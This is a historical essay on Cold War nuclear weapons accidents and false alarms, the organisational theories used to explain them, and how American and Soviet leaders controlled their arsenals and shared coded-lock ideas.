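American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness, on 22 October 1962, the day President John Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. The Strategic Air Command soon went a step higher. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, one Atlas intercontinental missile was already set up for a test flight, according to a passage by Sagan quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The Air Force put nuclear warheads on the base's other missiles, then fired the test missile across the Pacific on schedule early on 26 October. Nobody in authority seems to have considered how the launch might look to a Soviet observer who knew that Vandenberg was on alert. Because the flight went well, nobody had a reason to record it as a mistake. The launch was a serious lapse of judgement, but it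 may have carried only a small risk of war because the Soviets could probably see very little of Vandenberg in 1962. A day later, a U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia on a routine flight that nobody had thought to cancel either, and Soviet fighters went up to intercept it.

The alarm at Volk Field came closer to putting weapons in the air. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other airfields in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, ordering the pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. Their commanders had told them that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

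If the fighters had taken off, they would have gone looking for Soviet bombers, which is far short of attacking the Soviet Union. But the military did not learn enough from the episode to prevent something similar. In October 1973, during another DEFCON 3 alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a bomber base in Michigan set off the whole base's alarm. Crews ran to their B-52s and started the engines before the duty officer called them back.

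On the morning of 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported to NORAD, the warning command, that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned a few radars towards Cuba during the crisis. An operator had loaded a test tape simulating a Cuban launch just as a real satellite came over the horizon, and the two together looked like an attack. No second sensor corrected the mistake, and NORAD learned that the report was false only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. If a near miss is judged by what ended it, this one counts heavily against the system. It also showed that test data should never share equipment with live warning, which NORAD had still not learned 17 years later.

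In another of Sagan's cases, well-meaning crews deliberately broke the rules. They were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The design required two separate launch centres to agree before a missile could fire, but only one was ready, so the crews improvised a way for it to do the work of both. High reliability theory values this kind of initiative, but here it removed a safeguard against unauthorised launch.

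### The bomber that watched the radar

The warning radar at Thule in Greenland was so important that SAC kept a B-52 circling nearby. If NORAD lost contact with the station, the crew could look down and report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had merely failed. The flights were code-named Hard Head, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026), a history published by Military.com. The aircraft carried four hydrogen bombs because it was also part of the airborne alert.

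On 21 January 1968 the cabin of one of these aircraft became too cold. A 1970 special issue of the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Nuclear Safety* describes what followed. A spare pilot, sitting in for the copilot, followed approved procedure and turned the heating up to its maximum, which sent very hot air into the cabin. Somebody smelled burning rubber. The navigator searched the lower deck and found nothing, then searched again, moved a metal box and found a fire. It had started in foam cushions stowed near a heating vent. The pilot asked for an emergency landing at Thule, but the fire spread and the crew had to bale out. One of the seven men died. The empty bomber flew over the base and hit the sea ice seven miles to the west. The high explosive in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield.

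The accident illustrates Perrow's theory very well, because a faulty stowage habit, a cold cabin and a correct adjustment of the heating were each trivial. Sagan was more interested in the aircraft's purpose. If the bomber had hit the radar station, NORAD would have lost the station and the bomber's reports at the same moment. If a bomb had also produced a nuclear explosion, detonation sensors at the base would have reported it. Officers expected these signs from a Soviet first strike, so the aircraft meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused a very convincing one.

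Official accounts presented the crash as reassuring. The Pentagon's press release, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash summarises, said that the bombs were unarmed and so there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, although the bombs at Goldsboro had been unarmed too. The Air Force's magazine stated that the design of the weapons ruled out any nuclear reaction, called the clean-up a "classic example of international cooperation", and ended one article with "Mission completed in an outstanding manner". The clean-up was large and careful. Later stories that one bomb survived under the ice seem to be wrong. *The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen, 2009), a Danish study of 348 released American documents, rejected them.

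Washington ended armed airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed*. But Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) notes that senior Defense Department officials had been trying to end the flights for several years. They had good arguments after Palomares, but succeeded only after a second accident caused contamination.

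### NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes the former official Robert Gates's account of the calls to the home of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. His military aide, William Odom, first reported about 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates adds that Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour.

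Software that simulated an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live warning display. NORAD was testing on its live computer because, as its officers told Senator Gary Hart, their request for a separate test machine had failed for "lack of funds". NORAD never managed to reproduce the exact fault. The alarm ended because the warning satellites and radars, which reported directly to the other command posts, showed no missiles. By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

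Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo collected in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). He admitted errors and called for corrections, but found "considerable reassurance" about the reliability of the warning system. He wrote that a "freak incident" had stressed the procedures and that "the systems worked as designed". Officials, he said, had conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. According to records posted by the National Security Archive, however, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the first warning that an "Attack Was Underway". If both accounts are accurate, NORAD, which was responsible for judging the warning, still believed it after other officials had judged it false.

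Seven months later the same screens showed another false attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate by Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the night of 3 June. At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which saw no missiles, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's own display showed submarine missiles. The command posts soon agreed that the data were nonsense, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and each post's display showed something different.

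The false alarm came from the equipment that checked the communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles, so that they could tell the line was working. A faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. To close the matter, the Pentagon's duty officer called a formal threat assessment conference. The standard procedure for such conferences sent the Pacific Command's airborne command post into the air, although everyone already knew the alarm was false. On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

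Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had caught the machines' errors. They were right that nobody came close to launching missiles. Their case is strong for June 1980, when direct sensor data, which designers had provided for this purpose, exposed the error within minutes. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because they also found its management split among four Air Force commands and warned that false alerts would recur. Brown was less calm in private than in his memo of the previous November, telling Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

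### Why near misses leave confidence high

Suppose two independent sensors each have one chance in a hundred of missing a real attack and, over some period, one chance in a hundred of reporting a false one. If either can raise the alarm, the chance of missing an attack falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of a false alarm rises to about two in a hundred. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of missing an attack rises to about two in a hundred. With *n* sensors, the "either" rule gives a chance of *p*^*n* of missing an attack and 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* of a false alarm, where *p* is one sensor's chance of missing an attack and *q* its chance of a false alarm. Under both rules, adding sensors reduces one error and increases the other, so an organisation has to choose. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication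 of attack, which is the "either" rule. Afterwards SAC told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own.

The calculation also assumes that safeguards fail independently. But a backup can fail along with the thing it backs up, as the Thule bomber could have, or cause a failure of its own, as the line-check message did in 1980. People don't always act independently either. Before the mistaken flight from Minot in 2007, nobody checked what kind of missiles the bomber was carrying, because everyone assumed that someone else would. Sagan, in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, calls this "the problem of redundancy problem". Each added precaution makes the system more complicated and gives its operators a false sense of confidence.

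Blame distorts what organisations learn from a failure. Sagan's article reviews a book about an accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, when a 21-year-old repairman dropped a socket that pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo. The Air Force blamed David Livingston, a mechanic who died of his injuries, for switching on a fan without orders. A colleague who had gone in with him disputed this. The secretary of the Air Force called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate" and said that "accidents happen". Reporters heard that a wrong tape was to blame at NORAD in 1979 and a 46-cent chip in 1980. But operators had not loaded a wrong tape, and the chip could do harm only because somebody had designed a test message to look like an attack.

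*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) was the fourth report on the subject in under three years by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. It called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. Looking beyond the chip, it traced the larger trouble with the computers to fragmented management and to a 1970 order that NORAD use standard military machines, which lacked the capacity it needed. NORAD had protested, and the auditors had recommended an exemption in 1978, but in 1981 NORAD still had none. High reliability theory assumes that leaders put safety first and fund it, and here they had failed to do so despite having every reason to try.

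Secrecy keeps the lessons of an accident from other units that could use them. Even specialists knew almost nothing about the false alarms of October 1962 for many years, so NORAD's later designers could not easily have learned from the test tape. Secrecy also hides embarrassing facts. In 1979 officials let the *New York Times* believe that the warning had not been urgent enough to reach senior people, although it had woken Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) explains that the Thule flights were secret partly because Denmark had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, which the crash exposed as contradictory. Some information was never collected. Hart and Goldwater learned that before June 1980 nobody had recorded how often NORAD's computers or lines sent out false data, though its spokesmen guessed two or three times a year.

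Even when an alarm became known, officials could treat it as a success. Brown did so in 1979, and the State Department briefed NATO allies on the "redundant and complete nature" of American safeguards. Marshal Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote at the time that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". His complaint points to a weakness in Brown's reasoning, since an official who counts every contained alarm as proof that the controls work can change his mind only after the controls fail.

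### The reply, and Sagan's answer

The best and most familiar evidence for high reliability theory is that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and no false alarm has started a war. SAC's bombers flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert during and after the missile crisis without a crash. Organisations also learned. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the line-check message, installed a display of its outgoing messages and required its commander to release every warning. Sagan himself credits Damascus and other accidents with prompting solid fuel, less sensitive explosives and the stronglink and weaklink system.

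Perrow's theory also has a logical problem, because no experience could count against it if accidents confirm it and their absence means only that they have not happened yet. In 1994 La Porte complained that Sagan had set up a straw man, since the Berkeley researchers had described organisations that performed well but had never promised that good management would prevent all accidents.

Sagan answers by looking at how each danger ended, and finds that common sense, peaceful circumstances, Soviet restraint and chance did much to prevent disaster. He also asks what would have happened if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Overlap with a missile test was a real possibility. Hart and Goldwater list a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles on 15 March 1980, one of which seemed for a time to be heading in the general direction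 of the United States. The faulty chip produced its false warning of missiles eleven weeks later.

He argues that the fixes tended to remove the last cause and leave the conditions that produced it. In March 1980 NORAD's commander told the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. He was right about that fault, but a different one caused the June alarms. In 1985 the auditors testified that the command centre still lacked an uninterruptible power supply. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of that testimony, adds that false events had not stopped.

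Designed redundancy ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980, as high reliability theory predicts, but the way they started fits Perrow's theory better. His theory also fits both the start and the end of the 1962 radar report incident. Together, the cases refute the belief that good organisations had made the risk of serious failure negligible. They cannot show that catastrophe was likely, because we cannot tell from a list of small failures how often one would have become a large one.

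Probabilistic risk assessment multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each later barrier fails, so it can use near misses as data. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has applied it to nuclear deterrence, observes that crises vary by degree, whereas a pump in a power plant either works or does not. In the eighteen months to June 1980, NORAD staff held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the last stage, a missile attack conference including the president. By the reasoning applied to clean accident records, none in four rules out only a chance above about 53 per cent that such an alarm would reach the last stage. The record is therefore good evidence about the early steps but very weak evidence about the last, which matters most.

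### Luck and overconfidence since Sagan

Safety engineers have since objected to both theories. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that both confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous if the parts interact badly or the specification is wrong. The rods and timer at Goldsboro were reliable in this sense. They propose analysing how the whole system, including its managers and regulators, keeps hazards under control. Such an analysis would include the Thule bomber, which looked like a sensible precaution when considered alone.

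Other scholars have focused on luck. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy in 1962, put the peaceful outcome of the missile crisis down to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus magazine. Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, treats such remarks as more than modesty. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and traces it to failures to learn from past crises. His main case is France, where he finds some of the sources of overconfidence in acute form. Those who leave luck out of their account of a crisis will learn the wrong lesson from it. But Kennedy's caution and that of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also mattered, and nobody can say how much of the outcome was due to each factor.

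Psychological research suggests that the error is not peculiar to nuclear commands. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overwhelmingly overconfident about uncertain claims and especially prone to accept false ones as true. The study did not ask officials about the safety of their own weapons, so it is evidence only of a general habit, which secrecy and blame would make worse. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, which offers some hope that the habit can change.

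In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers starting their engines and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. American safeguards could not remove this danger, and a defence official would not rule it out. "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," he said, "that they have the safeguards we do."

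## American fears about Soviet control and the sharing of locks, 1961–1971

The defence official who hoped in 1980 that the Soviets had "the safeguards we do" wanted what the Kennedy administration had tried to bring about. Between 1961 and 1963, American officials let Moscow know that they were putting coded locks on nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviets would do the same. The little they knew about how Soviet leaders controlled their weapons was mostly reassuring.

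### Who would decide to fire from Cuba

The question of Soviet control became urgent on 16 October 1962, when Kennedy and his advisers first met to discuss the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, a partial transcript of Kennedy's recording of the meeting, shows McNamara insisting that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational. Once they were, he did not believe the Air Force could be sure of destroying them all before somebody fired some. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, doubted that this was the critical point. If the Soviets fired the missiles, he said, "we are in general nuclear war", so Moscow had "quite a different decision to make". McNamara answered that the Americans did not know how the Soviets communicated with the sites or "what kinds of control they have over the warheads". If he saw a warhead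 beside a launcher that could fire it, he would "strongly urge against the air attack".

Rusk treated a launch from Cuba as a decision for the Soviet government, which would have to weigh the loss of a few missiles against the destruction of its country. On that view, any missiles that survived an air strike would probably stay on their launchers. But if an officer in Cuba could fire them, the threat of American retaliation would have to restrain him while bombs were falling, perhaps after he had lost contact with Moscow. McNamara argued that because nobody in the room knew how tight Soviet control was, the plan should assume that it might be loose, which was a reasonable precaution.

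Two days later three American intelligence bodies reached a view closer to Rusk's. In their joint evaluation, which appears in the CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16 28 Documents 46 107*, they judged the missiles to be "Soviet manned and controlled". The analysts believed that any order to fire would come from the Soviet Union, but they had "not yet found" the communication links for it, so they must have been relying on what they knew of Soviet habits. They had also found no warheads and no storage site of the "standard, highly secure Soviet type", wording that shows they took careful Soviet storage for granted. They still advised assuming that warheads could be in Cuba. They estimated that crews could launch the missiles within 18 hours of a decision. Moscow would therefore have had some hours to stop a local commander who began preparations on his own, if it knew about them.

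By then McNamara was having second thoughts about a strike for a different reason. He feared what Soviet leaders would choose to do in response. John McCone, the director of the CIA, noted that McNamara especially emphasized Soviet retaliation "in Berlin or elsewhere", which the United States would be unable to control.

Kennedy's public position followed Rusk's reasoning. In his televised address of 22 October he said that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack, requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. This gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to keep control of their missiles. But if McNamara's doubts had been justified, the threat would also have committed Kennedy to answer one officer's unauthorised launch with general war.

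Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, finds that Kennedy and Khrushchev both made Rusk's assumption throughout the crisis. Each had serious problems commanding his own forces as units moved from peacetime routine to field deployment, yet each believed that the other remained in control. Each therefore mistook local actions on the other side for moves its leader had ordered. On 27 October, for example, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and Kennedy's advisers largely took it for a deliberate escalation.

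This evidence weakens any simple claim that governments think their rivals' forces are less well controlled than their own. A government can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival's leaders intend everything their soldiers do. In a crisis this may be the more dangerous mistake, because a government that takes an accident for a deliberate attack has a reason to retaliate instead of waiting.

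Later evidence largely supports the intelligence analysts on the formal chain of command. *Warsaw Pact*, a study of what the crisis meant for nuclear planning in the Soviet alliance, finds that the Soviet commander in Cuba had no independent authority to use nuclear weapons, and that cables from Moscow on 22 and 25 October forbade it. But McNamara had asked about control over the warheads, and these orders could not physically prevent their use. The Americans had also badly underestimated the Soviet force. Glaeser notes that the Soviets had 40,000 men in Cuba when the CIA assumed no more than a couple of thousand, and that some short-range nuclear weapons were already operational.

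### What a Soviet source told the CIA

The most detailed evidence about Soviet custody came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the Americans and the British. The CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1963) contains information up to mid-1961 and bears the codeword Chickadee, which the agency used for his material.

According to this source, the Soviets stored warheads and missiles separately and brought them together at a forward assembly point only after a decision to use nuclear weapons. The KGB, the state security service, guarded the depots and escorted warheads to the receiving unit in special railway cars. The army's artillery directorate handled storage and maintenance, and the General Staff planned the targets, so no single organisation controlled everything. A depot could issue a warhead only with authorisation from the Communist Party's Central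 Committee, passed through the minister of defence to the missile commander. The source said there was "no question" of a commander at the front having his own stocks.

The agency marked the information as unevaluated, and it should be treated only as one well-placed man's account. Some of it was hearsay. The source described a film of the first Soviet bomb test in which the pilot pressed a lever but the bomb did not fall until a radio signal came from the ground. The first Soviet bomb exploded on a tower, so either he or the lecturer who showed the film had confused it with a later test. His account of the depots is more credible because he had inside knowledge of the missile forces and the details are consistent with one another.

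If the account was right, Soviet control in peacetime was tight, and in one respect tighter than American control. SAC was then flying armed bombers around the clock, while Soviet missile warheads sat in depots guarded by a separate service. This kept the warheads from rogue missile officers but made them slower to use.

The arrangement controlled weapons by keeping them away from the people who could fire them. Once the KGB had delivered a warhead to a missile unit, nothing the source described would have prevented the unit from using it. The intelligence was therefore reassuring about ordinary conditions in 1961, but it gave little information about a crisis in which Moscow had sent the warheads out. McNamara's question in the Cuban case concerned such a crisis.

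Neither the CIA's source nor the October evaluation described Soviet control as loose. American fears came mainly from officials reasoning about what they did not know. McNamara's remark in January 1963 about low Soviet spending on safeguards was one such guess. He may have been right about the spending, but guards and separate storage are cheap compared with electronics and may work just as well while warheads stay in the depot.

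### Locks for American weapons

American officials came to worry about control of Soviet nuclear weapons while they were also worrying about control of their own. In 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study a "permissive link" for nuclear weapons. Some of the committee's members inspected NATO bases that November and December. According to the committee's side in a hearing published by the National Security Archive, these members then recommended electronic devices to the president to improve custody and command of the weapons. Agnew later described seeing allied aircraft on a runway, loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier.

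By July 1961 the Pentagon had proposed "interlocks" for weapons overseas. The State Department's *atomic stockpiles memorandum* shows that officials particularly liked an electronic version that someone, possibly the president, could trigger remotely, though they regretted that the technology was some years away. They were uneasy about a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff because they thought the military might be severely overestimating its own authority over nuclear weapons.

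Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with permissive action links (PALs). Officials feared an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*. In *Permissive Action Links* (1962), Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, gave Kennedy a choice of programmes for the weapons overseas, with costs and completion dates. His proposal became a crash programme for American weapons in Europe in early June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) sets out the programme.

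The United States did not put locks on all its nuclear weapons. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on PALs for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had considered a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Minuteman eventually got coded locks, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that SAC had set the codes to all zeros so that they would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

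Officials worried first about American weapons on allied soil, soon afterwards about Soviet weapons, and less urgently about the missiles that American crews looked after at Malmstrom in Montana. This order was partly justified, because a bomb on a foreign airfield with one guard was easier to misuse than a missile whose launch required two control centres to agree. But the Malmstrom crews had improvised a way round the two-centre rule during the missile crisis, so American missiles were open to misuse too. Officials seem to have based their confidence partly on who held the weapons, trusting their own servicemen more than allies or rivals.

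The White House was less inclined than the armed services to see the American arsenal as safe and the Soviet one as dangerous. Kennedy's advisers distrusted control of American weapons enough to stop deliveries to allies, and they proposed the same remedy for both sides.

### Telling Moscow

The first disclosure came in 1961, when Pentagon officials helped the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular weekly, with an article about American precautions. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel and a friend of Thomas Schelling, went further in December 1962, when he described the new locks at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He presented them as a form of restraint that the United States had adopted by itself and that the Soviet Union might sensibly adopt too. In 1963 Americans discussed the subject with Soviet contacts in Chicago and through Pugwash, a series of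 private conferences on arms control for scientists from both blocs.

Opponents of sharing locks had a political objection and a strategic one. The public might protest if it learned that the government was helping the Soviets with their nuclear weapons, weeks after a crisis in which those weapons had threatened American cities. The CIA's description of the Soviet depots shows why the strategic objection was serious. If Moscow kept its warheads under KGB guard because it feared losing control of them, that fear was also limiting the readiness of its forces. With reliable locks, Soviet leaders could send the warheads out in a crisis and go to full alert, knowing that nobody could fire them without the code.

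The strategic objection to sharing locks was that they would make Moscow more likely to disperse its warheads in a crisis. The risk of unauthorised use is *d* × *u*, where *d* is the chance that Moscow would disperse its warheads in a given crisis and *u* is the chance that somebody would then use one without orders. If locks made *u* ten times smaller, the overall risk would rise only if *d* became more than ten times larger. Since *d* cannot exceed one, this is impossible in any crisis where Moscow already had at least a one-in-ten chance of dispersing without locks.

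Sharing locks was therefore probably a sound way to reduce the risk of unauthorised use in the gravest crises. The objectors had a stronger case on other dangers. A coded lock does not keep a bomb's explosive from burning in a crash, or stop leaders who hold the codes from acting on a false alarm. Both risks grow as more weapons go on alert, as does the risk of a surprise attack, which many people in Washington feared more than any accident.

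The Cuban missile crisis weakened the objection, however. During the crisis, American analysts had to assume that Moscow might already have sent warheads to Cuba, and it had. Soviet leaders willing to do that without locks were unlikely to wait for locks before raising an alert. Withholding the idea would have left the weapons unlocked when an officer under attack might be tempted to use one.

The method of disclosure avoided much of the political objection. McNaughton gave a public speech about a device that the United States was installing for its own reasons. He handed over no hardware or codes, and no treaty had to go to the Senate. The disclosure also did not make American weapons easier to steal or misuse, because the protection lay in the code and in the way each lock was built into its weapon. The earliest locks were simple in principle, so a competent Soviet engineer who had heard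 the idea could design his own. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding later used the difference between simple and complex devices in a theory about when rivals can share safety technology.

The Soviet Union later adopted locks of this kind. Blair, who went on to study Soviet launch procedures, described missile crews who could not fire until the General Staff sent them unlocking codes. His account is good evidence that the locks existed but weak evidence that the American disclosure led to them. *Warsaw Pact* explains that Soviet leaders had worried about unauthorised use well before October 1962, and that the crisis strengthened their determination to keep all nuclear operations under strict central command. They especially feared that a local ally with different aims might misuse Soviet weapons, and Kennedy and Bundy had the same fear about NATO. Given these concerns, the Soviet government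 might well have developed coded locks on its own, and the disclosure may only have saved it some time.

Whatever its effect, the episode is strong evidence that American officials thought an unauthorised Soviet launch was possible. Otherwise it would have made no sense to accept some political risk and a possible military disadvantage to tell an enemy how to improve its control.

### The promise of 1971

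The disclosure had been informal and one-sided, but the two governments dealt with the subject as equals when they began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both delegations showed concern about accidental war in early discussions. They set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The groups had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971, and on 30 September the two governments signed an agreement on each subject in Washington, both of which came into force that day.

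The first of these, the Accidents Measures Agreement, has an unlimited duration. Saradzhyan (2020), in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?*, listed it as still in force in January 2020. It contains three main commitments:

- Each side will maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as it thinks necessary.
- Each will notify the other at once of certain events if they could create a risk of nuclear war. These include an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and the detection of unidentified objects by warning systems.
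- Each will give advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

The two governments are to use the hotline in urgent cases. The agreement also requires a government whose weapon is in an accident to try immediately to make it harmless or destroy it.

The first commitment, Article 1, binds each party to maintain and improve its "existing" arrangements "as it deems necessary". The word "existing" implies that both sides already had adequate arrangements, and "as it deems necessary" makes each government the only judge of its own safeguards. Neither had to install a PAL, describe its procedures or admit an inspector. In practice, almost nothing either government did at home could have broken this commitment. The United States could decide that a missile needed no lock, or later load a bomb with one of its two main safety switches bypassed,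 and still comply if it considered the remaining precautions sufficient.

Article 1 shows that neither government would accept its rival's judgment of its competence. Both were willing to say that accidents could happen, but neither would say that they were more likely on its own side. The article is not a sign of deep trust, since a government that relied on the other's safeguards would have wanted to know what they were. It is also hard to read as proof of special suspicion, because both sides had sound military reasons for keeping such details secret.

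The notification clauses require more trust, though of a limited kind. A government that receives a hotline message about an accidental launch has to decide within minutes whether the message is true. It cannot check, but it knows that the sender would also face destruction if the accident led to mistaken retaliation. The agreement depends on that common interest, which is easier to believe in than a rival's good management of its weapons.

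Later agreements built on the clauses that each side could check. Saradzhyan's list includes a 1987 agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals and a 1988 agreement requiring at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The United States could use radars and satellites to check whether a launch matched its notice. No agreement on the list similarly strengthened Article 1, so after 1971 each government could still judge the state of the other's locks only from the other's word and its own intelligence.

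## The Soviet record and Soviet fears of American weapons

In the 1960s American officials had to guess how the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons. Researchers have since learned much more, though they still know far less about Soviet weapons than about American ones. The most careful account is *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a working paper by Pavel Podvig from the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which he runs. It relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because Podvig found almost no documents about accidents.

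### Who held the warheads

For about a decade the weapons industry stored Soviet bombs as components, which its own specialists would have assembled and delivered to the troops. In 1958 the Defence Ministry gave the job to a new organisation, the 12th Main Directorate, which still does it. The directorate kept the warheads in its own depots, and the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without them. To arm a missile or a bomber, the directorate's men would have had to take a warhead out of storage, bring it to an agreed point and fit it. Penkovsky also told the CIA that the troops who could fire the weapons did not hold them, but he named the KGB and the army's artillery directorate as the custodians.

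Podvig found no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. The bombers seem to have taken off with such weapons only for nuclear tests. He knows of one landing with a live bomb, after an aborted test.

From the late 1950s, by contrast, navy crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once the weapons were on a ship. The rocket forces moved in the same direction in the second half of the 1960s, when they began to put missiles in silos. The directorate's men installed the warhead and then handed the armed missile over to its crew.

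At first none of these weapons had coded locks. A unit that received an order to use them compared the code in the order with one that the General Staff had sent out in advance. This protected against forged orders but could not stop a crew from firing without an order. Podvig dates the locks only to "much later", so for some years crews may have had armed missiles with little but discipline to stop them from firing. American worry about Soviet locks peaked between 1961 and 1963, when the warheads for land-based missiles were normally kept in depots, and it would have had a firmer basis a few years later.

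### A launch order in two stages

In the late 1960s rival Soviet missile designers quarrelled so bitterly over what their missiles were for that people called it the "small civil war". A government commission settled the matter in favour of a "deep second strike". Soviet forces would absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, instead of launching on warning. The strategy needed a command system that would work under attack, and its designers also made it very hard to use by mistake. In peacetime the equipment is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. Podvig describes how the leaders would have changed that:

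1. The warning system raises an alarm. It passes through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff.
2. The duty officer there sets up a conference call that probably has to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals, the Russian nuclear suitcases. It makes the system able to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.
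4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders can then order a launch, or decide against one.

Podvig thinks the Soviet general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, as an American president can. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes one way the system may have ensured this. The launch order could not go out without a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike there would be no such signal, so General Staff officers would have had to generate it by hand, on the orders of both the general secretary and the defence minister.

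A backup system called Perimeter could send the launch order by radio from rockets flying over the silos if other communications failed. Its Western nickname, the Dead Hand, comes from a version that would have worked automatically once sensors detected nuclear explosions. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the automatic version existed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) introduces interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted as the Soviet Union was ending. General Andrian Danilevich told BDM that the Soviets had dropped the automatic version because it was too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said it was in place for use in a crisis. Podvig agrees with Danilevich, based on Soviet documents.

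### As unlikely as an asteroid

The designers of this system reportedly set a target that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's only source is his 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who knew the history of the Soviet strategic forces. An asteroid a kilometre across, big enough to do worldwide damage, hits the Earth perhaps once in half a million years. If the designers meant an asteroid of that size, their target was a risk of about two in a million a year.

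As with the American arsenal, the clean record cannot confirm such a figure, because fifty years without an unauthorised launch rule out only yearly risks above about 6 per cent.

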